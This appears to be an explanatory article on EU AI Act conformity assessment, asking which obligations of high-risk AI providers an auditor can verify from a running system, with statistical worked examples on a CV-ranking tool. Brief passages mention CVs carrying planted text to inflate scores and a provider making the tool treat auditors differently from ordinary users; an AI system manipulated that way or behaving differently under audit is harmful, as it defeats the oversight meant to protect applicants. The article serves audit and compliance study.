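# Limits of conformity assessment for AI systems: which obligations can be verified after deployment

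## What does a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act consist of?

In a conformity assessment, the maker of a regulated product shows that the product meets legal requirements, normally before selling it. Makers of lifts, toys and pacemakers have done this in the European Union for decades. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends the procedure to "high-risk" AI systems. These are roughly systems whose failure could injure someone, and systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a university place or a loan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

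Many of the requirements apply for as long as the system is in use, but the assessment mostly takes place once, before release, and the company that built the system usually carries it out. An outsider who later checks compliance may be able to verify some requirements by testing the running system, but may need records from its development to verify others. Still other requirements may mainly concern the company.

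Article 3 of the Act defines the parties (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the July changes marked). The provider is the person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name or trademark. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, while the deployer's main duties are to follow the instructions for use and supervise the system in operation. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. A market surveillance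 authority is the public body that checks products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal.

### A method from product safety law

The procedure comes from the New Legislative Framework, a pair of EU laws from 2008 that most European product safety rules are based on. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe its two halves in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The first is a system of supervision in which private bodies check products and a single public accreditation body in each country checks the private bodies. The second is a template for legislators, with eight standard assessment procedures, or "modules", labelled A to H. Under Module A the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, while under Module H1 an outside body examines both the product's design and the manufacturer's management system.

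The European Commission chose this framework to spare manufacturers a second assessment, because AI is increasingly built into products that other laws already regulate. A medical device with an AI component therefore goes through the medical-device procedure, with the AI requirements added. This makes the framework quite complex, since the Act sets out only some of the procedures and relies on other laws for the rest.

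### From classification to the CE mark

The provider first determines whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, and providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify.

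Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body, find a gap in the product rule, because whether an AI component counts as high-risk depends on how dangerous legislators thought the product was before it contained AI. Their example is custom-made medical software whose errors could lead to a patient's death. This software is in the highest risk class for medical devices, but custom-made devices (apart from certain implants) need no third-party assessment, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. The July amendment narrowed the product rule further by excluding components that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar ends, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

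A high-risk system has to satisfy Articles 9 to 15, and these are what the assessment is about:

- **Article 9, risk management:** throughout the system's life the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level.
- **Article 10, data governance:** the provider must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for bias.
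- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before release the provider must compile a file that demonstrates compliance, and must then keep it up to date.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system must automatically log events while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers must receive instructions for use, and must be able to interpret the system's output.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must allow people to supervise the system effectively, which includes the ability to override or stop it.
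- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform at an appropriate level on all three, and do so consistently.

The assessment also covers Article 17, which is not on this list. That article requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how the company designs, tests, monitors and corrects its AI systems.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 is the main evidence in any assessment, and Annex IV sets its minimum contents. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, its architecture and design choices, how the data were obtained, selected and labelled, the tests and their results, the human oversight arrangements, and the risk management process. The documentation also includes a plan for post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to keep collecting data on the system's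 performance in use. Smaller companies may provide this information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It then affixes the CE marking, in digital form if the system exists only as software. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking. For most Annex III systems, the provider also registers itself and the system in an EU database before release. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally instead, and entries for police and migration systems are not public. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

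### Internal control and the notified body

The Act contains two assessment procedures of its own. Annex VI describes the first, internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design, development and post-release monitoring of the AI system match that documentation. No outsider takes part, and the provider keeps the documentation to itself unless an authority asks to see it.

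The Annex VII procedure involves a notified body and, as Jacobs and colleagues note, largely mirrors Module H1. The provider applies to a body of its choice and pays for the assessment. The body examines the quality management system and, if satisfied, approves it. It separately examines the technical documentation, for which it can obtain access to the training, validation and testing data. It may require further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, only if it shows that it needs this access and that every other reasonable means of verification has failed. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

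Which procedure applies depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (from critical infrastructure to justice) | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where such standards do not exist or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
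| Products under Annex I, Section A (toys, lifts, medical devices and others) | Whoever the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added |
| Products under Annex I, Section B (cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery) | No assessment under the AI Act; the product law governs |

Seven of the eight headings in Annex III require no third-party assessment. The CE marking on a recruitment tool or a credit-scoring system is therefore based on the provider's own assessment. Biometrics is the exception, and who assesses a biometric system also depends on the customer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, a reproduction of the legal text, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when the system is for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions.

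Until recently, the arrangement for products was weaker than the table suggests. Jacobs and colleagues, whose article was complete by March 2026, compared the product laws in Annex I with the AI Act. They found that several of the procedures those laws allow, including Modules B, C, F and G, involve no compulsory audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. An AI system could go through such a procedure without anyone examining the organisation behind it, although that examination is central to both Annex VI and Annex VII. That July, the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 43(3) so that the procedure for these products now includes an assessment of the quality management system and the audits that follow it. The recitals describe this as a technical correction, but it addresses a substantial part of the criticism.

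Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. The same amendment clarifies that a manufacturer may still do this when its product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. For products that fall under both Annex I, Section A and Annex III, the product procedure takes precedence.

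### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are hard to apply without standards. Article 15, for example, requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such wording into technical criteria. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, here CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and then cites the finished text in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A provider who follows the cited standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

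Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but a provider that demonstrates compliance by other means has to justify its choice of criteria. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same legal effect. The July amendment also specified that a system fulfilling the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

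The standards are very late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the delays. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised deadline of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was published in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. It concerns the provider's organisation, so it does not cover the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling facial recognition would have to use a notified body, because the standards that could allow self-assessment do not yet exist.

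### The position in December 2026

The rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for Annex I products will apply from 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that standards and guidance were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment. Until the new dates, providers have no legal duty to put a system through the procedure, although some may choose to do so early.

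Some systems will never undergo conformity assessment. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some products may also face fewer requirements, because the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and can apply instead of the AI Act's requirements.

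National preparations were behind schedule when the amendment passed, although the Future of Life Institute notes that designating the responsible authorities was one of member states' first tasks after the Act entered into force. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that "almost two years have already passed largely unused" for setting up national designation procedures, and doubted that one more year would make up for it. Some supervision will fall to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out.

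According to *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, only notified bodies may perform third-party assessments under the Act. A member state gives an organisation this legal power, called designation, by notifying it to the Commission and the other member states. Organisations usually prove that they deserve designation through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body confirms that they meet the technical standards for a certain kind of assessment. Accreditation alone does not give them the legal power to perform third-party assessments under the Act.

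In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA described itself as the first accredited certification body for biometric AI under the Act (DEKRA, 2026). The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA wrote that it was now "authorized" to assess such systems, but its announcement mentions no designation by a member state. Without one, its certificates would not count as third-party assessments under Annex VII, despite the accreditation.

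Bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may temporarily assess the AI in those products as well, provided that the authorities have already checked them on certain points of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin to apply. Each designation covers only certain kinds of system. The July amendment introduced a list of codes to identify them, with separate entries for emotion recognition, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. The amendment does not state how many bodies member states have designated so far. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies and the activities each may carry out, which shows who can legally issue a certificate.

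## What makes an obligation checkable after a system is deployed?

A tool that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system, and its provider assesses it by internal control. Suppose the tool reads CVs and a job description, scores each applicant, and ranks them by score for a recruiter. The provider trained it on past hiring decisions. An employer has used the tool for a year, and an auditor who had no part in building it wants to know whether it meets the Act's requirements.

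The auditor can check some things by using the tool, for example by submitting CVs and looking at the scores, or by trying to override a ranking. But Article 9 also requires the provider to have tested the tool before release, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The auditor can't tell whether that happened from what the tool shows a recruiter.

### The criterion

Suppose two firms sell the same CV-scoring tool, with identical parameters. One firm tested it before release against thresholds it had fixed beforehand. The other ran no tests and produced the same tool by luck. Only the first firm complied with Article 9, but both tools give every CV the same score, so neither testing them nor examining their internals can show which firm complied.

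The general rule is that an auditor can verify an obligation from the deployed system only if no two development histories, one compliant and one not, could produce the same observable system. In symbols, let h be a development history, meaning everything the provider did or failed to do. Let O(h) be everything the auditor can observe of the resulting system, and let C(h) be 1 if the provider met the obligation and 0 if it did not. The obligation passes if, for every pair of histories h and h′:

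O(h) = O(h′) ⇒ C(h) = C(h′)

A single pair that breaks this rule, like the two firms above, shows that the auditor needs evidence from outside the system.

What an auditor can observe depends on their access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The employer also sees the user interface, the instructions for use and perhaps the logs, while an authority might obtain the model's parameters. More access can make more obligations checkable, but not the duty to test before release, because the two firms' tools are the same at every level of access. The provider's test reports, if genuine, would show whether it met that duty, but they are evidence about the tool's history and not part of the tool.

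Meeting the criterion does not guarantee that a check will succeed. The auditor may lack suitable test cases, and any finite set of tests leaves a margin of error.

### When use can reveal a breach but never confirm compliance

For some obligations that fail the criterion, observing the system can still reveal a violation. An observation confirms compliance if the provider complied in every history that could have led to it, and refutes compliance if the provider complied in none of them. Otherwise, the observation doesn't determine whether the provider complied. An obligation is one-sided if some observations can refute compliance but none can confirm it.

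The risk management duty in Article 9 is an example. If the tool puts every applicant who has taken parental leave at the bottom of the list, the provider either overlooked a foreseeable risk or knew about it and left it far too high. It is hard to see how a provider that had complied could end up with this result. But a year without any such result does not show that the provider ever looked for risks, because it may just have been lucky.

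Robustness is one-sided for a different reason. Article 15 requires the tool to resist inputs designed to make it go wrong, such as a CV manipulated to get a higher score. Robustness meets the criterion in principle, because two tools that respond identically to every possible CV are equally robust. However, nobody can try every possible CV, so although one successful manipulation counts against the provider, a thousand failed attempts do not rule out that the next one will work. Accuracy is easier to check because it is an average, which an auditor can estimate from a sample.

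For one-sided obligations, finding no violation does not establish compliance. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, explain that software designed to check compliance automatically can label a non-compliant system compliant if it does not receive all the relevant facts. They regard this error as especially serious because nobody then repairs the system. A human auditor who can examine only the running system can make the same error.

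### Three classes of obligation

A behavioural obligation governs what a system does, so an auditor can test it on the running system. Outsiders have done this for years. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites an audit by the news organisation ProPublica that found bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a tool the US justice system uses to predict reoffending.

A design-time obligation concerns how the provider made the system. Auditors can check it only with evidence created during development, such as dated test reports or records of where the training data came from. This evidence is often poor. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers tend to regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional, partly because they often work on several projects at once.

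A system-independent obligation applies to the organisation, which can meet or break it regardless of what the particular AI system does. For instance, the provider of the ranking tool must have a quality management system, and would be in breach without one even if the tool were flawless.

An auditor cannot tell from the running tool whether a provider has met its design-time or system-independent obligations. For system-independent obligations, an inspector can visit the company today and see whether its procedures work, and a company without procedures can introduce them. Design-time omissions are harder to repair. If nobody recorded how the training data were selected, and the people who selected them have left, an auditor may never find out whether the provider met its duty.

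### A test for where to enforce a requirement

A related classification comes from work on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email or purchasing software. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ask which requirements software can enforce while an agent is running, and which ones belong elsewhere. They put four questions to each requirement:

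- **Observability (O):** can anyone observe the relevant event before or at the moment of action?
- **Decidability (D):** is the rule clear enough for a machine to apply?
- **Timeliness (T):** can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- **Attestability (A):** if enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct the evidence later from logs, traces, signatures or attestations?

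An attestation here is a cryptographically signed statement, usually from secure hardware, of which code or model ran. Each answer is 1 if the property holds strongly enough for the setting and 0 if it does not. For a requirement r, two formulas then give its place:

runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)

assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

A requirement is thus a candidate for automatic enforcement if the first three properties all hold. If at least one of them fails but the evidence survives, the requirement should mainly be a matter for later audit. Koch and Wellbrock describe two further classes in words, which makes four. Applied to the ranking tool, they might look like this:

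| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime-enforceable | Software can block the action or demand approval in time | No rejection goes out until a recruiter has approved it |
| Post hoc auditable | Prevention is weak or partial, but records show whether the rule held | Over a year, the shortlisting rates of men and women differ by no more than a set amount |
| Human-judgment dependent | The meaning of the rule is contested or depends on context | The ranking is fair |
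| Design-time only | Nobody can observe or reconstruct the key facts from operation | The provider examined the training data for bias |

The classes overlap, since a vague requirement with good records satisfies the second formula but also depends on human judgment. In one of their examples, an agent buys supplies for a company under the requirement that its ranking of suppliers "should remain fair and contestable". They class this requirement as dependent on human judgment, with an audit afterwards, and suggest periodic audit reports and a register of exceptions as evidence. They would presumably class a similar requirement for ranking applicants the same way.

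Koch and Wellbrock's placement test helps a company decide where to control its own agent, whereas the criterion helps an auditor determine whether a provider complied. A control has to act in time to prevent a wrong rejection, but an auditor can establish months later that the rejection was wrong. The placement test also does not separate how a system was built from how the company is run, since its design-time class includes architecture, choice of vendor and company processes. And it accepts logs as evidence regardless of who keeps them, although an outside auditor has to ask who does.

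Decidability, however, does add something to the criterion, which assumes a clear line between compliance and breach. The AI Act often doesn't draw one. Suppose an auditor finds that the ranking tool agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters in 87% of cases. Article 15 sets no figure, so even with a good measurement the auditor can't decide whether the tool complies until a harmonised standard supplies a threshold or a way to choose one. Using agreement with the panel as the measure also assumes that the panel's choices were right.

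The placement test is largely untried. Koch and Wellbrock derived it from 24 sources and illustrated it with an invented scenario. They acknowledge that it leaves room for interpretation and that researchers still need to test whether different people would sort the same requirements the same way.

### Sorting the provider's duties

The table below sorts the provider's main duties into the three classes, using the text of the Act that Osborne Clarke reproduces. "Mixed" means a duty has parts in more than one class. The last column shows what an auditor can establish from the system in use, without the provider's records.

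| Duty | Class | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What the system in use can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Mixed: mainly design-time, partly system-independent | Risk file; dated test plans and thresholds; later reviews | Provider | Refute only |
| Article 10, data governance | Design-time | Data sets; records of their origin, labelling and examination for bias | Provider and its data suppliers | Refute at most |
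| Article 11, technical documentation | Design-time | The file, with proof of its date | Provider | Nothing, unless the auditor also has the file |
| Article 12, logging | Behavioural | Logs from trial runs | Deployer or provider | Confirm or refute |
| Article 13, transparency | Mixed: behavioural and design-time | Instructions for use; tests of the performance they state; development records behind them | Deployer (instructions); provider (records) | Confirm in part |
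| Article 14, human oversight | Mixed: behavioural and design-time | Trials of the override and stop functions; observation of users; reasons for the chosen measures | Deployer and provider | Confirm that the functions work, but not that oversight is effective |
| Article 15, accuracy | Behavioural | Results on cases with known answers | Anyone with access and test cases | Confirm or refute, within a margin of error |
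| Article 15, robustness and cybersecurity | Mixed: behavioural and design-time | Attack and failure tests; records of protection against tampering with training data | Anyone with access (tests); provider (records) | Refute only |
| Article 17, quality management | System-independent | Written procedures; signs that staff follow them | Provider | Nothing |
| Article 18, keeping documents | System-independent | The archive | Provider | Nothing |
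| Article 49, registration | System-independent | Database entry | Public register, for most systems | Nothing, but the register can confirm the entry |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Mixed: system-independent and design-time | Monitoring plan; collected data and analyses | Provider, partly deployers | Nothing |
| Article 73, incident reporting | System-independent | Reports, compared with incidents known from elsewhere | Authority (reports); provider and deployers (incidents) | Refute only |

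Only the logging and accuracy duties are purely behavioural. Mixed duties need the most care, because an auditor who verifies one part can mistake that for proof of the whole. For example, Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy, which an auditor can test. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data, and the auditor needs development records to check that description.

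Article 14 is similarly difficult to check in full. An auditor can test the stop button by pressing it, but the provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That is harder to verify, because whether a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon really questions the ranking depends on the recruiter as much as the tool.

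An auditor of a mixed duty therefore has to combine tests with documents, and the software tools for this are not ready. Marino and Lane write that existing compliance checkers either analyze texts, such as technical documentation and logs, or test models and data sets, and they list combining the two as future work.

An auditor can sometimes show that a provider failed to report a serious incident, but a lack of reports doesn't show that the provider complied. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory ranking could count as one. If a court finds such discrimination and the authority never received a report, the provider may have broken Article 73, though the auditor would still have to show that the provider or the employer knew about the incident. If there are no reports, the provider may have had no incidents or may have concealed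 them.

A public register entry shows whether a provider registered its system, but not whether the information it entered is correct. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must register it too. According to the recitals of the July amendment, published on EUR-Lex, legislators shortened these entries but kept the duty to register, and authorities can request the provider's written reasons for claiming the exemption. An authority has to read those reasons to judge whether the provider was entitled to the exemption, because the register shows only that the provider claimed it.

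### Who holds the evidence

The provider holds most of the evidence in the table, and under internal control no outsider sees it before release. Market surveillance authorities can obtain much of it later. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. Under Article 21 they can also request the logs that the provider controls. The employer and a rejected applicant do not have these powers and would have to persuade an authority to act.

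Some evidence may also be deleted before an authority investigates. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, but the minimum for logs is six months, and Article 18 does not list the data sets among the records to be kept. An authority that investigates the ranking tool after three years should find a description of the training data, but may not find the data itself or the logs from the first year of use.

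*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models the economics of responsible AI, treats a provider's auditability and the independent capacity to check it as separate quantities. Adding documents to a process that the provider controls may increase auditability without increasing the independent capacity to check it.

### Counting verification methods

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to list the checks a full assessment needs, and it gives a rough idea of how many an auditor could carry out on the finished system. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and proposes 66 methods for verifying them. Seven of the requirements follow the ethics guidelines of an earlier EU expert group, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical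 documentation and record-keeping.

They label each method as a "control", which checks processes and safeguards, or a "test", which evaluates the system empirically. They also give each method one or more targets: the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. A count of the entries in their tables gives these totals:

| Requirement | Methods | Tests | Touch processes | Touch final product |
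|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
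| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **66** | **13** | **45** | **25** |

Only six methods (9%) are tests that target the final product. Forty-five methods (68%) target the provider's processes, and 24 of those target nothing else. In this scheme, an auditor with access only to the running system would lack most of the evidence.

The 9% figure does not show how much of the Act can be checked after deployment, partly because the labels do not match the criterion. Several "tests" only establish whether the provider did some testing. The entry for red teaming covers whether testers deliberately attack the system, and the entry on performance covers whether the provider has compiled its validation evidence. Both are among the six. Other methods could be checked after deployment but are not labelled that way. Manual override counts as a control, although an auditor can try it. The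 fairness metrics are listed as targeting the data, the model and processes but not the final product, although an outsider could calculate such metrics from the ranking tool's scores.

The totals also depend on how finely one divides each subject. Risk management has nine methods, two of which are about deciding whether the system is high-risk. The sub-requirement on accuracy has a single method, which checks whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. If Buscemi and colleagues had also split accuracy into nine parts, tests would make up a much larger share of the total. They describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and expect others to divide the obligations differently. Some such choice is unavoidable because, as *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) points out, someone has to interpret abstract legal duties before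 they can become technical and organisational controls.

In a case study, Buscemi and colleagues apply the mapping to a system that the vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They record that the developers evaluated early models with heavy simulated traffic as stress testing and tried synthetic attacks as red teaming. An auditor with access to the finished system could repeat both tests and might learn more from them than from the original reports, but the results would not show whether the developers had ever run them.

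## What can be measured on a running system, and how surely?

An auditor of the applicant-ranking tool can test compliance with the behavioural obligations by submitting CVs, reading the employer's records and watching recruiters at work. For each obligation, the table shows what the auditor observes, what they can compute from it, and what is missing.

| Obligation | Observed | Computed | Missing |
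|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rankings of people with known job performance | Share of correct decisions | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Robustness | Responses to damaged or manipulated CVs | Share of tests that the tool fails | Rare failures and untried attacks |
| Outcomes for different groups | Who reaches the shortlist | Difference in selection rates | Applicants' protected characteristics |
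| Logging | Log entries from trial runs | Share of trial events in the log | Real events that never reached the log |
| Notices | Messages to test applicants | Share of applications that trigger a notice | Whether real applicants read it |
| Human intervention | Override and stop functions; reactions to planted errors | Share of errors that recruiters catch | Recruiters' behaviour when nobody is testing them |

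All of this assumes that the tool treats an auditor like any other user, which a dishonest provider can prevent.

### Accuracy without true outcomes

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the provision, requires a system to stay appropriately accurate throughout its lifecycle. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs cases with known right answers. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the right answer might be how well each applicant would do the job. The employer learns this months after hiring someone, and never learns it about the people it rejected.

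Suppose 400 people apply, the employer hires the 100 whom the tool ranked highest, and a year later 80 of them are doing well. If none of the 300 rejected applicants would have done well, the tool was right about 380 people out of 400, or 95%. If all 300 would have, it was right about only 80, or 20%. The employer's records are compatible with both figures and everything in between. A larger sample doesn't help, because with 40,000 applicants and the same proportions the range would still be 20% to 95%.

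The employer could narrow the range by hiring a random sample of low-ranked applicants, but this is expensive. Alternatively, the auditor can ask experienced recruiters to judge every applicant's CV, but this measures the tool's agreement with recruiters, not how well applicants would perform at work. Since the provider trained the tool on past hiring decisions, the tool and the recruiters may also share prejudices.

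Even with a complete set of answers, an accuracy figure can hide differences between individual answers. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. The eight configurations tested differed, for example, in whether the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different configurations. Even when nothing changed between runs, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average.

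Two versions of the ranking tool could likewise be equally accurate yet reject different people. An auditor can check for this by submitting the same CVs several times and counting how many applicants move on or off the shortlist.

The auditor also needs to know which cases the provider left out of its accuracy figure. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label changed. The experiment covers one task and one model, and some of the human labels are debatable. For example, a question about a women's refuge in financial difficulty could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare. But the selection effect is not specific to parliamentary questions. Yorke also notes that the Act requires consistent performance without prescribing a measure of agreement between repeated runs,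 so providers have some freedom in what they report.

### Robustness and rare failures

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. For example, an auditor can test a CV-ranking system's resilience by submitting CVs with typing errors, unusual layouts or text planted to raise the score, and counting how often the ranking changes when it shouldn't.

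Rare failures need very large samples. If the tool fails on each case with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 such tests. Both results apply only to cases like the ones in the sample. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so a low failure rate on randomly chosen CVs is weak evidence that the system resists deliberate manipulation.

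The auditor then has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because the Act gives no number. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes a framework that makes this choice visible by recording every threshold with its justification. The framework consists of 43 pass-or-fail checks for AI systems that generate text. For robustness, it runs attacks and compares the share the system withstands with a threshold based on the provider's own documented baseline and a minimum drawn from the state of the art.

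Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. It reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit with roughly 75% less labour. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two systems, and the comparison cannot reveal problems that both audits missed. The provider's baseline also affects the threshold, so an outsider should check that the provider didn't set it conveniently low.

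### Unequal outcomes between groups

The simplest measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable outcome. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of 400 men and 25% of 400 women. The gap is 5 percentage points, but another 800 applicants would have produced a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures this variation:

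SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.25 × 0.75/400) ≈ 0.032

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 6 points, in each direction, so it runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. The auditor can't distinguish the gap from zero, but also can't conclude that the tool treats men and women equally, since a gap of 10 points would fit the data too.

To narrow the margin to 2 points, the auditor needs this many people in each group:

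n = 1.96² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.02² ≈ 3,800

If the employer receives 400 applications from each group per year, that takes nine and a half years. The provider could combine data from several employers to finish sooner, but a large gap at one employer might then disappear in the average. The calculation also treats applicants as independent, which is only roughly true when they compete for a fixed number of places.

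Knowing the size of the gap doesn't settle whether the tool discriminates, because the Act sets no maximum gap and the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) lists several other definitions of fairness that take such differences into account. Equality of opportunity here compares selection rates only among applicants who would do the job well, which again is unknown for those who were rejected. Conditional statistical parity compares applicants who share some legitimate characteristic, such as years of experience. It doesn't require knowing how well they would do the job, but it divides them into smaller groups, which widens the margins of error.

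All these measures require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Employers often know applicants' sex and age, but they may have no data on ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats these as "special categories" of personal data and restricts their use.

Until the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to look for bias. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use sensitive data to check a ranking tool for bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the data, record why it needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias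 or the retention period ends.

These conditions protect applicants, but they also limit what an outsider can check. An independent auditor cannot obtain the individual records on this basis and would probably have to rely on totals that the employer or provider calculates. Nobody can recalculate those totals once the records are deleted. The new provision also does not require employers to look for bias, so an employer who prefers not to know about it can choose not to collect the data.

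An auditor can avoid using sensitive data by inventing the applicants. Paul and Nandy's framework tests text generators by changing only a demographic detail in a request and checking whether features of the answer differ significantly. For the ranking tool, an auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, with each name suggesting a different ethnic background. If the scores differ consistently, the name is the cause. But real groups also differ in schools, addresses and career breaks, and a tool that ignores names may still disadvantage a group through these differences.

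### Repeated looks at the data

An auditor who wants to catch discrimination early won't wait nine years for one large test, but testing every month raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tool is fair and each month's test on new data has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. An ordinary test's 5% guarantee holds for one test at a sample size fixed in advance, so it fails when the auditor keeps testing and stops as soon as a result looks significant.

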